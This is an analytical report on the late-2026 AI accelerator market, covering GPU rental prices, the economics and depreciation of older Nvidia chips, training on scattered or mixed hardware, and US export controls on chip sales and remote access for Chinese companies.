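The evidence that chips are really being used is strongest at the large labs. Anthropic would hardly have restricted paying subscribers in the spring if it had many idle chips. Its restrictions applied to busy hours, and a company with enough chips for its busiest hour will have spare ones at night even if it is not hoarding them.

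By late November, rents had begun to fall. According to Ornn figures cited by SpaceX资讯, B300 rents were down 24 percent from their mid-October peak, H200 rents were down 16 percent from their 11 November peak, and B200 rents were down 8.8 percent from 8 November. Faisal relays a report that rental indexes were fairly steady, which seems to contradict this. The choice of starting date explains part of the difference, since Parekh reports that B200 rents were still 48 percent higher than in late August.

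The start-ups' surplus servers, and the fall in rents for small lots in particular, are consistent with hoarders giving up chips. Start-ups usually hold hundreds or a few thousand chips, and lots of that size were getting cheaper. But Asian data centres also began offering capacity to American customers in November, and much of that may have come in small lots too.

Expected supply explains the fall in long-term rents better than hoarding does. According to reports relayed by Faisal, prices on some multi-year leases dropped by 30 to 40 percent within a few weeks. Customers signing for several years care less about whether they can find a chip this month than about what chips will cost in 2028. Parekh quotes a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. JPMorgan made that estimate in June, however, so it can't by itself explain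 a sudden fall in November. Customers may have become less confident that demand would keep up with the growing supply.

The shortage at the large labs probably comes mostly from real use, while hoarding made it harder for small customers to find chips. If the surplus chips come mainly from hoarders, new tenants should rent them within a few months, and the total amount of AI work should rise. Weak spending by AI customers would be a more serious cause, because few new users would then rent the start-ups' surplus chips, even at much lower rents.

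## What older chips can supply

In late 2026 an A100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020, rented for less than a quarter of the price of a B200. A customer who can't get or afford new chips may do well with old ones, but only for some kinds of work.

### What changed between generations

The table gives Nvidia's specifications for the usual server versions. The last row divides rated power by 16-bit speed.

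| | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shipped | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations a second | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Shortest floating-point format | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory speed, terabytes a second | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8.0 |
| Link to neighbouring chips, gigabytes a second | 600 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Chips in one fast-linked group | 8 | 8 | up to 72 |
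| Rated power | 400 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| Energy per trillion operations | 1.28 J | 0.71 J | 0.44 J |

Arithmetic speed usually limits training. Generating text depends more on memory speed, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new token. From the A100 to the B200, arithmetic became 7.2 times faster, memory 4 times and links between chips 3 times. An A100 therefore lags a B200 less at generating text than at training.

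Number formats widen the gap between older and newer chips. A chip that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16 fits twice as much of the model into memory and calculates about twice as fast, but less precisely. The A100 can do 8-bit arithmetic only on whole numbers, which is good enough for running some models but awkward for training them.

Nvidia's H200 shows what memory is worth by itself. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* points out that it is the H100's processor with more and faster memory, yet it produces up to 1.9 times as much output with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training.)

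### Work that suits old chips

The A100 can be the cheapest chip for running a suitable model. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compares chips by their September rental cost per million tokens produced at full use. Running gpt-oss-120b cost $0.12 on an A100, $0.15 on a B200 and $0.27 on an H100. That model uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs little arithmetic. Llama 2 70B, which uses all 70 billion, cost $0.28 on the A100 and $0.16 on the B200.

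The comparison is rough because Ornn took the A100 and H100 results for gpt-oss-120b from different testers using different software, and estimated the A100's Llama figure. Better software on the H100 could reverse the two chips' ranking, but it would take a sixfold error to make the A100 look worthless.

Older chips can also handle work that doesn't need fast responses. Ornn argues that long-running agents, batches of test questions and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks) all tolerate delay. A company can run these on whichever chip is cheapest and save its new chips for customers who are waiting.

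Researchers still use old chips heavily. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 15,327 mentions of the A100 in research papers, compared with 9,823 for the H100 and H200 and 902 for Blackwell chips. These counts lag current use because papers appear months after the experiments, and the A100's count has stopped growing while the H100's has doubled. But an A100 works well for fine-tuning a small model (training it further on a narrower task), which takes a few chips for hours or days.

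Older chips have too little memory to run the largest models easily. According to Wing VC, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters needs about 1,053 GB in 16-bit form, but a server with eight H100s holds only 640 GB. The owner has to store the model at lower precision or split it across two servers, and the link between servers is much slower than the links inside one. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 GB even at 8 bits, which requires 13 H100s or 6 B200s. SemiAnalysis says that inference with models this large often runs best on racks that join 72 new chips, while H100s can still offer the best value for training.

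### The same training run on three generations

The H100 is good value for training, as the cost of a 10^27 FLOP run shows. Such a run needs about 129,000 B200s for 100 days. The calculation below uses Silicon Data's late-2026 rents of $3.08 for the H100 and $7.21 for the B200, and a rent of $1.56 for the A100. It assumes that all three chips run at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. For electricity, it uses the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* that a whole site draws about twice its chips' rated power.

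| | GPU-hours | Rent for the run | Chips for 100 days | Power for the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2.2 billion | $3.5 billion | 930,000 | 740 MW |
| H100 | 702 million | $2.2 billion | 293,000 | 410 MW |
| B200 | 309 million | $2.2 billion | 129,000 | 260 MW |

An H100 does 44 percent as much arithmetic as a B200 and rented for 43 percent of the price. The estimates change somewhat with other price indexes. At $2.74 an hour, the price of completed H100 rentals in mid-October, the cost of the H100 run would fall to $1.9 billion. At early December's range of B200 prices, the B200 run would cost $2.0 billion to $2.8 billion. With 8-bit arithmetic, the H100 and B200 runs would each cost about half as much, but the A100 run would still cost $3.5 billion.

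If many customers can use either chip, the two should cost about the same per operation. When the B200 is the better bargain, customers rent it until its price rises. Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. In early March, Ornn's B200 rent was only $0.28 above its H200 rent, so arithmetic cost about half as much on a B200 as on an H200. B200 rents then roughly tripled. If the chips are substitutes, each old H100 that comes onto the market also eases the shortage of new chips, by the equivalent of a little under half a B200.

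But customers don't rent chips for arithmetic alone. The H200 is no faster at arithmetic than the H100, yet Ornn's November rent for it was $6.53, about twice the H100's. At that price the same training run would cost $4.6 billion. The premium is close to what the H200's advantage in generating text would justify, which suggests that customers running models were setting its price. The tie between the H100 and the B200 may be partly coincidence, and it could disappear if memory became easier to get.

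The rents in the table are also prices for small lots. Nobody could rent 930,000 A100s at $1.56, and there may barely be that many. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts Nvidia's computing revenue at $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023, when the A100 was its main product, and the chip's price at $10,000 to $15,000. Even if all that revenue had come from A100s, Nvidia would have sold only 750,000 to 1.1 million of them that year.

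### When a chip stops being worth running

An owner has already paid for an old chip, so the purchase price no longer matters to the decision to keep it. The chip is worth running as long as:

rent × share of hours rented > electricity + space + repairs

Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts the cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, nearly all of it for data-centre space. He found A100s renting for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour. At the lower price, a chip rented out 70 percent of the time still brings in an average of $0.71 an hour. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, describes the same floor on rental prices from the owner's side, since leaving a powered rack unused is a poor alternative to renting it out.

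When electricity is scarce, the owner also gives up the chance to put a new chip in the old one's place. By rated power, two and a half A100s occupy the place of one B200. If the B200 costs $55,000 with its share of the rack, and running costs are the same for the same power, the comparison looks like this:

| Dollars per hour | 2.5 old A100s | One new B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Late-2026 rent | 3.90 | 7.21 |
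| Running costs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Purchase price spread over five years | none | 1.26 |
| Left for the owner | 2.90 | 4.95 |
| Left for the owner at five-year contract prices | 2.13 | 1.62 |

The last row uses Ornn's estimates that the rate on a five-year contract is 80 percent of the monthly rate for an A100 and 54 percent for a B200. An owner who expects today's rents to last would do better to replace the A100s, if it can get B200s, while one who expects rents to fall as Ornn's term prices imply would do better to keep them. The two options are close enough that the trouble of refitting an old hall could decide between them.

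Few chips wear out before their owners retire them. Zeoli notes that Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft had retired the V100 after eight years. Neither company did so because the chips had stopped working. At a research cluster in Illinois, staff replaced 0.36 percent of A100s and 0.82 percent of H100s a year. Those rates rest on only six replaced cards, so the difference between them means little, but both are far below the 9 percent annual failure rate that critics often cite. That figure is based on interruptions to Meta's 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s, including memory errors, most of which a restart fixes.

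Older chips may lose software support before they wear out. In August 2025, after eight years, Nvidia stopped supporting the V100's generation in new versions of its programming tools. On the same timetable, the A100 would lose support in 2028.

### The dispute over six years

When a company buys a server, it deducts the price from its profit gradually over the server's expected life, usually in equal yearly amounts (straight-line depreciation). For a $40,000 chip, the yearly charge is $6,667 over a six-year life or $13,333 over a three-year life. The company spends the same cash either way, but its reported profit is higher with the longer life.

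Large cloud companies had been lengthening their estimates of how long their servers would stay useful. According to DSHR's Blog (2025), Microsoft went from four to six years in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. Amazon and Oracle went from five to six years in 2024, and Meta went from five to five and a half in January 2025. Critics thought companies should be shortening their estimates, since Nvidia was releasing a new design about every year.

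The investor Michael Burry made the best-known version of this case in November 2025. He accused hyperscalers of understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* cites an Economist estimate that server lives of one to two years could cut the market value of big technology companies by $2 trillion to $4 trillion. H100 rents had been falling for more than two years, which supported the critics' case.

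Older chips were still in demand in 2026, contrary to some forecasts. In late 2025, CoreWeave re-let a batch of H100s at 95 percent of the original price. By spring 2026, SemiAnalysis had heard of H100 contracts renewed at the same rate customers had agreed to two or three years earlier. In August, CoreWeave disclosed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's debut. An executive quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* said his neocloud was still running GPUs that it had written off completely.

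Most of these statements come from companies that own old chips, and a renewal price depends on who is renewing. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Microsoft provided 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, so a renewal between those two would be weaker evidence about the market than one between CoreWeave and a customer it relies on less.

Ornn, whose data are broader, compared rents with a straight-line six-year depreciation schedule and found them 9 to 143 percent above it. Rents at the bottom of that range would be back on schedule after falling 8 percent, and those at the top after falling 59 percent. H200 rents fell 16 percent in the second half of November alone. Ornn also has an interest in the subject, since a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* lists protection against falls in GPU resale value among the company's products.

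Zeoli thinks both sides should focus on when a chip earns its money rather than how long it lasts. His example is an H100 that cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network, and is rented out 70 percent of the time. After running costs, it earns $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in the second and $14,700 in the third. He expects about $12,000 in each of the next three. Six years may be the right depreciation period, but the chip earns half of its six-year total in the first two years, while straight-line depreciation charges only a third of its cost in that time. In a fleet growing 75 percent a year, depreciation equals 29 percent of the cash the chips bring in. If growth stopped, that share would rise to 40 percent, and profits would fall even if no chip had failed.

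That H100 had paid for itself before the end of its second year, so its owner would have made a profit even if it had lasted only three years. A later buyer faced more risk of a loss. H100 servers cost about $35,000 per chip in the listings Epoch AI collected. On Zeoli's assumptions about running costs and use, a server at that price would take 4.4 years to pay for itself at the October 2025 rent of $1.70, but 2.1 years at $3.08.

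### Durable chips or scarce ones?

High rents for old chips in 2026 could mean that the chips have long useful lives, or only that customers couldn't get anything better. Rents from before the shortage help to separate these explanations. One-year H100 contracts fell from about $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, while neoclouds were competing for customers. That is close to the $1.78 expected after two and a half years if rent falls in a straight line to zero over a six-year life, and far above the $0.51 expected with a three-year life.

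This is fairly good evidence against a three-year life, though it comes from one chip. Short-term rents fell faster, from more than $8 in the summer of 2023 to $3.60 by early 2025, because the 2023 price included a large premium for immediate access. Scarcity probably accounts for most of the rise from $1.70 to about $3 since October 2025, because only better software made the H100 more useful as it aged.

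Cheaper new chips would pull old rents down. Nobody will pay more for an old chip than the same work would cost on a new one:

highest rent for an old chip = rent of a new chip × work done by the old chip ÷ work done by the new chip

The table applies this to training, which depends on arithmetic speed, and to generating text, which often depends on memory speed. The $2.70 in the bottom row is the upper estimate of the hourly cost of building capacity for new chips. Competition would push B200 rents to roughly that level if the shortage ended.

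| B200 rent | H100 ceiling, training | A100 ceiling, training | A100 ceiling, generating text |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.21 | $3.17 | $1.00 | $1.80 |
| $4.00 | $1.76 | $0.55 | $1.00 |
| $2.70 | $1.19 | $0.37 | $0.68 |

At $2.70, an A100 used for training would no longer cover its $0.40 of running costs, but it would still be worth keeping for text generation. An H100 would be worth running for either use. The A100's actual rent of $1.56 is already too high for training but not for text generation, which fits the view that few people now train large models on it.

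Ornn's long-term prices are hard to reconcile with this. They imply that in the fourth and fifth years of a contract an A100 would rent for 74 percent of its monthly price, or about $1.15, and a B200 for 31 percent, or about $2.24. Arithmetic would cost 3.7 times as much on the A100 as on the B200, and even memory speed would cost about twice as much. Some customers might pay that because they have a small job that needs one whole chip, or software they don't want to change, but it is more likely that one of the two estimates is wrong.

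### How much of the world's compute is old?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s (Blackwell chips in the large-rack version) at the end of 2025, and puts them at roughly 40 percent of the world's computing power. Each does about two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100, so together they equal 8.5 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had shipped 4.3 million H100s and H200s by October 2025, which had half that much computing power, or about 20 percent of the total. If there were 1.5 million A100s, which is a guess, they added about 2 percent. The rest came mainly from chips designed by Google, Amazon and others, and some of those were old too.

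These shares shrink quickly because the total is growing. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If it grew that much during 2026 and nobody retired any chips, all the chips sold before 2026 would together supply about 38 percent of the total at the end of the year. The H100 and H200 would supply about 8 percent and the A100 less than 1 percent.

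Older chips supply a smaller share of the capacity to run AI agents. Li measures that capacity with an index that covers memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. The index grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, so chips from a year earlier would supply only about 22 percent of the capacity.

The useful life of AI chips is disputed, but it makes little difference to total compute for now. With total compute growing 2.6-fold a year, chips more than three years old provide about 6 percent of it, and scrapping them all would set it back by roughly three weeks of growth at most. If sales stopped growing, useful life would matter a great deal, because a fleet of chips that last six years would be twice as large as one of chips that last three.

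Even 8 percent of a very large total is useful to people without new chips. A training run the size of GPT-4's, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would take roughly 5,900 H100s for 100 days and cost $43 million at late-2026 rents, which a well-funded start-up can afford. All the H100s and H200s together could carry out nearly 15 runs of 10^27 FLOP at once.

Most older chips aren't available, because hyperscalers own most AI compute and the large labs have been renewing their old contracts, some through 2028. Newcomers will get many more old chips only when the labs have enough new ones to let those contracts lapse, so a shortage of new chips also makes old ones harder to get.

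### Training on scattered or mixed chips

The old chips that become available are spread across many sites. According to Epoch AI, the largest single site as of February 2025 was SpaceX's Colossus 1, with the computing power of 200,000 H100s. Even a site that size would take 146 days to perform 10^27 FLOP, so anyone relying on old chips would probably have to link several smaller sites.

In ordinary training, all chips exchange their adjustments to the model after every step. For a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, these adjustments total 2,000 GB, which takes 160 seconds to send between two cities over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. If the computing in each step takes 10 seconds, the chips would spend 94 percent of their time waiting.

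In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a way around this called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In tests, eight groups of chips matched the usual method's results while communicating 500 times less. If the two cities exchanged data once every 500 steps, waiting would take about 3 percent of the time. However, the test models had at most 400 million parameters, and the method may lose quality on models a thousand times larger.

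The start-up Prime Intellect used a similar method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The chips were busy 83 percent of the time. The run shows that the method works outside one company's network, but it took only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and 10^27 FLOP is about 17,000 times as much.

Each site also has to hold a complete copy of the model. Training takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would fill at least 200 H100s. A hundred companies with 64 spare chips each couldn't use this method to train a model that large, though they could train a smaller one.

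Mixing chip generations causes a different loss, because faster chips can end up waiting for slower ones. If a developer joins 10,000 B200s to 10,000 H100s and gives every chip the same amount of work, the B200s finish early and the cluster performs like 20,000 H100s. Dividing the work in proportion to speed could raise that to nearly 33,000, but the software is harder to write and the H100s' smaller memory limits how the model can be split. Mismatched chips reportedly added to SpaceX's trouble with Colossus 1. INTELLECT-1 used only H100s, so it is not evidence that mixing works.

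Reinforcement learning suits scattered and mixed chips better. The model makes many attempts at a task, and each attempt can run on a separate group of chips that only occasionally needs a fresh copy of the model. New chips in one building can update the model while old chips elsewhere run the attempts. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of a developer's compute, old chips become more useful for training large models, provided the model fits in their memory.

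## How export rules change who gets chips

A company with enough money can get accelerators by ordering from Nvidia and waiting, renting them, or buying from a reseller, unless a government forbids it. US export rules restrict Chinese companies in all three markets. The effect on everyone else depends on who gets the chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have used.

### When a ban only moves chips

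Suppose factories make a million chips this year and Chinese companies would buy 150,000 of them, but the United States bars the sales. If other buyers already want more chips than they can get, they buy the 150,000 instead, and the ban moves chips between countries without reducing the total in use worldwide.

This works only if the other buyers want the same model, have power for it and can pay:

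chips that find new users = min(chips withdrawn, chips of that model others still want, chips they can power, chips they can pay for)

If the other buyers want 200,000 more chips and can pay for them but have power for only 120,000, then 30,000 of the withdrawn chips stay idle. Nvidia can't fix this by cutting its price, because the buyers would still lack the electricity to run more chips.

In 2025 US export rules left Nvidia with a large stock of H20s, slower chips it had designed for China, and it had trouble selling them elsewhere because other customers preferred faster ones. It had similar trouble with the H200 later that year. Factory capacity is easier to redirect than finished chips, because a wafer or a memory stack can still go into whichever design customers want.

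Export law, rather than world supply, limits how many chips a barred company can get. The company could not legally buy more even if world output doubled, and it would pay a great deal for a licence even if other countries had a surplus. This can be true even if the ban leaves the world's total unchanged.

Supporters of export controls do not need the total number of chips in use worldwide to fall. If American companies have 900,000 chips and Chinese companies have 100,000, moving 50,000 chips from China to the United States widens the gap from 800,000 to 900,000. Leaving those 50,000 chips unused would widen it only to 850,000. Reallocation therefore helps a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but not one that wants to slow AI development worldwide, because the same number of chips stays in use.

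### Do sales to China take chips from American buyers?

Senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, on the reasoning that allowing chip sales to China would leave fewer chips for Americans. The act would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China or other countries under US arms embargoes, and to certify that the exports would not delay American orders. The Senate passed the measure in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill that December.

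Nvidia opposed the act. The company said it never deprived American customers to serve other countries, and that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. Huang has also argued that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That could be true even if the sales left American buyers with fewer chips.

Whether selling chips to China leaves fewer for American buyers depends on whether the chips already exist. A finished H200 that no American wants can go to China without reducing the American supply. A new H200, however, uses memory, packaging and silicon that Nvidia could put into a better chip. IFP estimates that each H200 made for China deprives American buyers of 1.7 times its performance, and this figure can be reproduced from the memory alone. An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM and a B200 carries 192, so the memory in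 100 H200s would equip 73 B200s. Each B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, so the 73 B200s would have about 1.7 times the performance of the 100 H200s. The table repeats the calculation for other inputs, assuming that 30 H200 packages or 16 B200 packages fit on a packaging wafer.

| If this input is the scarcest | B200s Nvidia could make instead of 100 H200s | Work they would do, in H200s |
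|---|---|---|
| Memory | 73 | 167 |
| Packaging | 53 | 121 |
| Processor dies | 50 | 114 |

Selling H200s to China hurts American buyers most when memory is the scarcest input, as it was in 2026, but the H200 makes poorer use of all three inputs than the B200 does. To fill the Chinese orders reported in January 2026, Nvidia would have had to make at least 1.3 million H200s beyond those it had in stock. That would have taken enough memory for about 950,000 B200s, roughly half of what Nvidia delivered in the October quarter. Chinese and American buyers were therefore competing for the same capacity, which Nvidia eventually moved to newer chips.

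One weakness of the act was that its effect depended on supply. Giving Americans the first chance to buy does little in a glut, because they will decline, but comes close to a ban in a severe shortage. An American company could also order chips it barely needed, just to keep them from a Chinese competitor.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed sales of the H200 chip to China case by case from January. According to the Federal Register notice, the exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the chip and that making it for China won't divert "global foundry capacity" from similar or better products for American users. The recipient needs adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips.

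The reference to foundry capacity may leave a gap, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from memory makers, not foundries. If officials interpret the phrase narrowly, an exporter could truthfully certify that it was taking no foundry capacity from Americans while using up memory they needed.

### What Chinese companies can get

A Chinese company that wants H200s needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments. It could also rent chips abroad or buy cards weak enough to comply with US rules, but *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that supplies of both were running short. Nvidia could reportedly fill only about $700 million, or 1 percent, of a $70 billion order. The order is a poor measure of demand, because buyers inflate their orders in a shortage. It would equal about a sixth of Nvidia's expected revenue for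 the year, while Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Chinese factories fill only part of the gap. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the United States has banned from sale to China since December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, could produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. Each chip has about 80 percent of an H100's speed, so together they would match the computing power of nearly 90,000 B200s, less than a week of Nvidia's output. Chinese companies could make more chips until their stockpiles of imported memory ran out, and CXMT may have produced more than SemiAnalysis forecast over a year ago.

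China also has idle chips. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* quotes Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, who told a conference in November that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time". The spare chips are often the wrong model, in the wrong region or free at the wrong hours. A company whose software runs on Nvidia's chips can't quickly move it to an idle Huawei cluster.

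Smugglers supply some of the chips that export rules keep out of China. In late November, reports placed one of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. According to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026), the server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia under licence in late 2025. How it reached China is unconfirmed. One rack does not show how widespread smuggling is, but if Gigabyte's account is right, licensing the first shipment did not keep the chips out of China.

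Grey-market prices are more informative. Downing's headline figure for a B300 system in early November was $2.8 million. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that the price in Shenzhen was up to $3.4 million per server by 25 November. These servers usually hold eight chips, so each chip was priced at up to $425,000. A legal buyer pays about $55,000 for a Blackwell chip, including its share of the rack.

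The difference of about $370,000 per chip roughly measures the value of permission to buy, although part of it covers the smuggler's costs and risks. If the server were rented out 80 percent of the time at late November's world price of $7.19 an hour per chip, it would earn about $400,000 a year and take more than eight years to earn back its $3.4 million price. Anyone who pays that much must therefore have a more valuable use for the chips or expect far higher rents inside China. Vendors may also be asking for more than they get.

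### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent advanced chips abroad even if it could not buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the United States has required a licence since November 2023 to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies, even outside China. But the bureau (BIS) had concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

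ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rented chips this way in Norway. Morales (2026) reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary used a cluster belonging to the British neocloud Nscale and provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. In 100 days, 2,000 B200s could do about four-fifths of the computation used to train GPT-4.

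The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It introduced two licence requirements, which some press reports treat as one.

| | Licence for serving Chinese companies | Licence for five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centres anywhere in the world | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
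| When a supplier needs it | It knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company based in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or another listed country | It sends advanced chips there, whoever the data centre's tenants are |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media | Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, if the required reports are filed |

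The other listed countries are Macau and those under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. BIS will decide case by case whether to license chips for data centres that serve companies from these places.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold for a significant volume as a total processing performance of 12 million. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For a B200, this is 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, so the threshold is about 333 B200s, which would fit in five large racks. That many chips could do about an eighth of GPT-4's training in 100 days. ByteDance's cluster in Norway was six times over the threshold.

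The threshold applies to a single data centre, or to several networked to work as one. Chinese companies might therefore rent 300 chips from each of many unconnected owners. They could run finished models that way, but connecting the sites to train one large model might put them over the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting to BIS on the threshold and the counting method before the 19 January 2027 deadline.

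The rules also cover later changes of use. For example, a data centre that bought its chips for European customers needs a licence before it provides that much computing power to a Chinese one. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS also made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to get advanced processors from foreign foundries, which they might have used instead of renting.

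The exemption for recommender systems will be hard to police because the same chips can also train language models. ByteDance clearly needs recommender systems to rank videos, so the company renting it the chips would have to check what ByteDance runs on them.

Companies had started to turn away Chinese tenants before the rule. In early November Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). After the rule came out, some sellers went further and refused to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, citing CNBC). The law permits small volumes without a licence and larger ones with one. But a seller can get into trouble for what it knew about a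 customer, and refusing all Chinese tenants is cheaper than investigating who owns each one.

### The first fortnight

Nvidia stopped some shipments almost immediately. Morales (2026), *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, reported that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had instructions to suspend deliveries to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. Based on documents seen by Nikkei Asia, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts All Server Shipments for Export Compliance Re-Checks* describes a much wider order from late November. Orders Nvidia approved before the rule must go through its trade-compliance review again, which usually takes eight weeks or longer. Customers in the affected regions reportedly can't reapply yet.

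If Nvidia stopped shipping servers worldwide for eight weeks, it would hold back about $80 billion of revenue and badly miss its $130 billion forecast for the quarter. A halt that covers only certain destinations, or that ends quickly for most customers, is more plausible.

The chief executive of Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing power, told Bloomberg that Asian neoclouds that had served Tencent and other Chinese companies had excess capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". According to the company's index, the rent for a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, but was still above the $4.55 of a year earlier.

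Two people told CNBC that the B300s offered for resale in November were meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. According to Stan, one seller gave the rule as its reason for selling. Yet Taiwan's China Times reported waits of 26 to 40 weeks for new B300 orders and 14 to 26 weeks for new GB300 orders.

Firms that track prices saw only a small effect. In *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch interviews, Sizov (2026) reports that Ornn's head of markets described a slight, one-time dip in on-demand rentals around the time of the rule. Silicon Data's head of research had seen no evidence that the rule affected demand. The chief executive of the neocloud General Compute said prices had hardly moved and estimated that perhaps one gigawatt of computing power would return to the market.

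One gigawatt is about 480,000 GB300s, or three to four weeks of Nvidia's output. If the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in 2026, as it did in a recent year, these chips would make up about 2 percent of the total at the end of the year. That is a small share of all compute but a large one for the short-term rental market, because most chips are on long contracts. If the whole gigawatt had arrived at once with no renters waiting for it, rents should have fallen by much more than 7 percent.

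### Lost demand, delay or misplacement

A server without a user in late November may have been surplus to global demand, delayed by paperwork, or in a place where the users permitted to rent it had not yet found it. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| | Rents | Waits for new chips | Chips the rule set free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost demand | Keep falling | Get shorter | Stay unsold even at much lower prices |
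| Delay | Hold steady or rise | Get longer | Stay in warehouses until the checks are done |
| Misplacement | Dip, then recover | Change little | Find users in other countries |

The rental figures are mostly evidence against a fall in demand. Even after its fall, the B300's rent was 58 percent higher than a year earlier. In early December Ornn's price for a B200 was $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months earlier. SemiAnalysis reported a smaller rise, from $5.52 to $6.62. If customers everywhere were using less AI, B200 rents should have fallen too. A temporary surplus of the newest chips in Asia would affect B300 rents most.

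Other Ornn figures from late November weaken this comparison. They showed B300 rents down 24 percent from their peak, more than a slight dip, and H200 and B200 rents below their peaks too. B300 rents peaked in mid-October, a month before the rule, so something else must have started the decline. SpaceX cut its prices in November, start-ups were trying to sublet servers, and Nvidia's 51 percent requirement may already have pushed out some Chinese tenants. Parekh notes that the curbs arrived just as a lot of other computing power was coming up for rent. The rule probably caused part of the fall, but no published figure shows how much.

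Sizov cites bank analysts who think the rule could cut Nvidia's sales by as much as $66 billion next year. Nvidia's forecast already left out direct sales of data-centre processors to China, but it may have included chips for Asian data centres with Chinese tenants. In August, Nvidia's customers' forecasts exceeded what it could supply by about $123 billion. If those forecasts were accurate, Nvidia could lose $66 billion of demand and still sell every chip, with $57 billion of orders unfilled. But if true demand was 7 percent below the forecasts, the gap would be gone.

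Short sellers, who profit when Nvidia's shares fall and so have good reason to choose a high figure, put its exposure higher, at up to 20 percent of data-centre revenue. On next year's expected sales that would be about $130 billion, enough to close the gap even if customers had not exaggerated. Their estimate and the bank's lead to opposite conclusions about whether other buyers would take all the chips, so the reallocation argument depends on the true figure, which nobody outside Nvidia knows.

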